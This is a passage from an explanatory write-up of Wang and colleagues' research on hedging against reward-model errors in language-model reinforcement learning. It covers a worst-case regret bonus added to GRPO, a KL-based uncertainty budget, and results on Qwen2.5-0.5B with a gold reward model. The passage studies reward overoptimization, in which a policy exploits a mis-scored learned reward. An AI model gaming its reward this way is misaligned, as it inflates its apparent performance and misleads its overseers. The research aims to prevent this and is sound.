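Both rules randomise more as the budget grows. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* recommends randomising for a related reason, which is that always choosing the policy with the highest estimated value favours policies whose value is overestimated. But with a very large budget, both rules approach a uniform distribution over all possible responses, and for a language model nearly all of those are gibberish.

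Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks all responses correctly, even with the wrong scores, the regret rule earns at least as much true reward as the worst-value rule with the same budget. This is because the regret rule always puts at least as much probability on the top one, top two or top three responses, as the table shows. But when the ranking is correct, no hedge is needed, since always giving the top response is better still. The theorem doesn't apply to the length example, where the learned ranking is wrong.

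The other theoretical comparison allows wrong rankings but assumes that the true reward is in the set. The worst-value rule's possible loss again depends on how well the training data cover the best policy, while the regret rule's possible loss depends on the difference between the best policy and each rival that some reward in the set would make optimal. This helps the regret rule if the rivals are similar to the best policy, because the part they share cancels. But the regret bound can be far weaker if one plausible rival relies on responses that the data hardly cover.

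### From the formula to training

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so the algorithm samples 16 per prompt and adds a bonus to the learned reward of each. The bonus is largest for responses with high scores and low probabilities relative to the rest of the sample, and a temperature setting controls how widely the bonus is spread. The algorithm otherwise follows GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that favours responses scoring above their group's average, and the bonus adds negligible computation.

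The budget grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy:

$$\delta = \delta_0 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This follows from the Donsker-Varadhan bound. The reported runs used only the second term, with $\alpha = 10$ and the KL smoothed over 20 updates, so the hedge was almost absent at the start of training. They used the KL only to set the budget and included no policy KL penalty.

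The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion parameters. It answered prompts from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. A small reward model supplied the learned reward, and a separate, stronger one supplied the gold reward. The two reward models scored the same response higher in 85.7 per cent of test pairs. The table gives each method's highest gain in gold reward over the initial policy during training, averaged over five random seeds. PPO is an older algorithm that also trains a network to predict rewards.

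| Method | Peak gold reward | Learned reward at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst regret, spread bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Worst regret, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Worst value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

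The full regret method did best, and worst value did worse than no hedge. But the simpler regret method, which gives the whole bonus to one response, also did worse than plain GRPO and PPO. Improving on ordinary training therefore also required spreading the bonus and letting the budget grow. The worst-value method had a fixed budget, so the fairest comparison of regret with worst value is probably 1.17 against 0.79, still a clear difference.

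Tuning may have helped the full method win. Wang and colleagues tried five values of $\alpha$ and four temperatures for it, guided by the stronger reward model, and describe no comparable search for worst value. The $\alpha$ they chose was the largest they tried. Finding the peaks also requires measuring the gold reward throughout training. The ensembles' five members were small text encoders, which probably gave worse scores than the single reward model used elsewhere. This may be why averaging did worse than using one model here, although it had helped in earlier ensemble experiments.

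Answers were at most 128 tokens long. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a "gold" reward model stood in for people, and it also labelled the 20,000 pairs used to fine-tune the learned reward. With a better learned reward, which agreed with the gold model on 95.2 per cent of pairs, the methods performed much more similarly. The lack of a policy KL penalty in the experiments matters more in practice, since most teams already use that penalty as a hedge and would want to know whether the regret bonus adds anything to it.

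The poor result for worst value doesn't transfer directly to a KL ball over reward models. In the Wasserstein set, the adversary can lower every response's reward equally easily, so the only defence is to spread probability evenly, which shifts it from good answers to mediocre ones. A KL adversary can only exploit disagreement among the reward models, so it can't lower the reward of good answers on which they agree.
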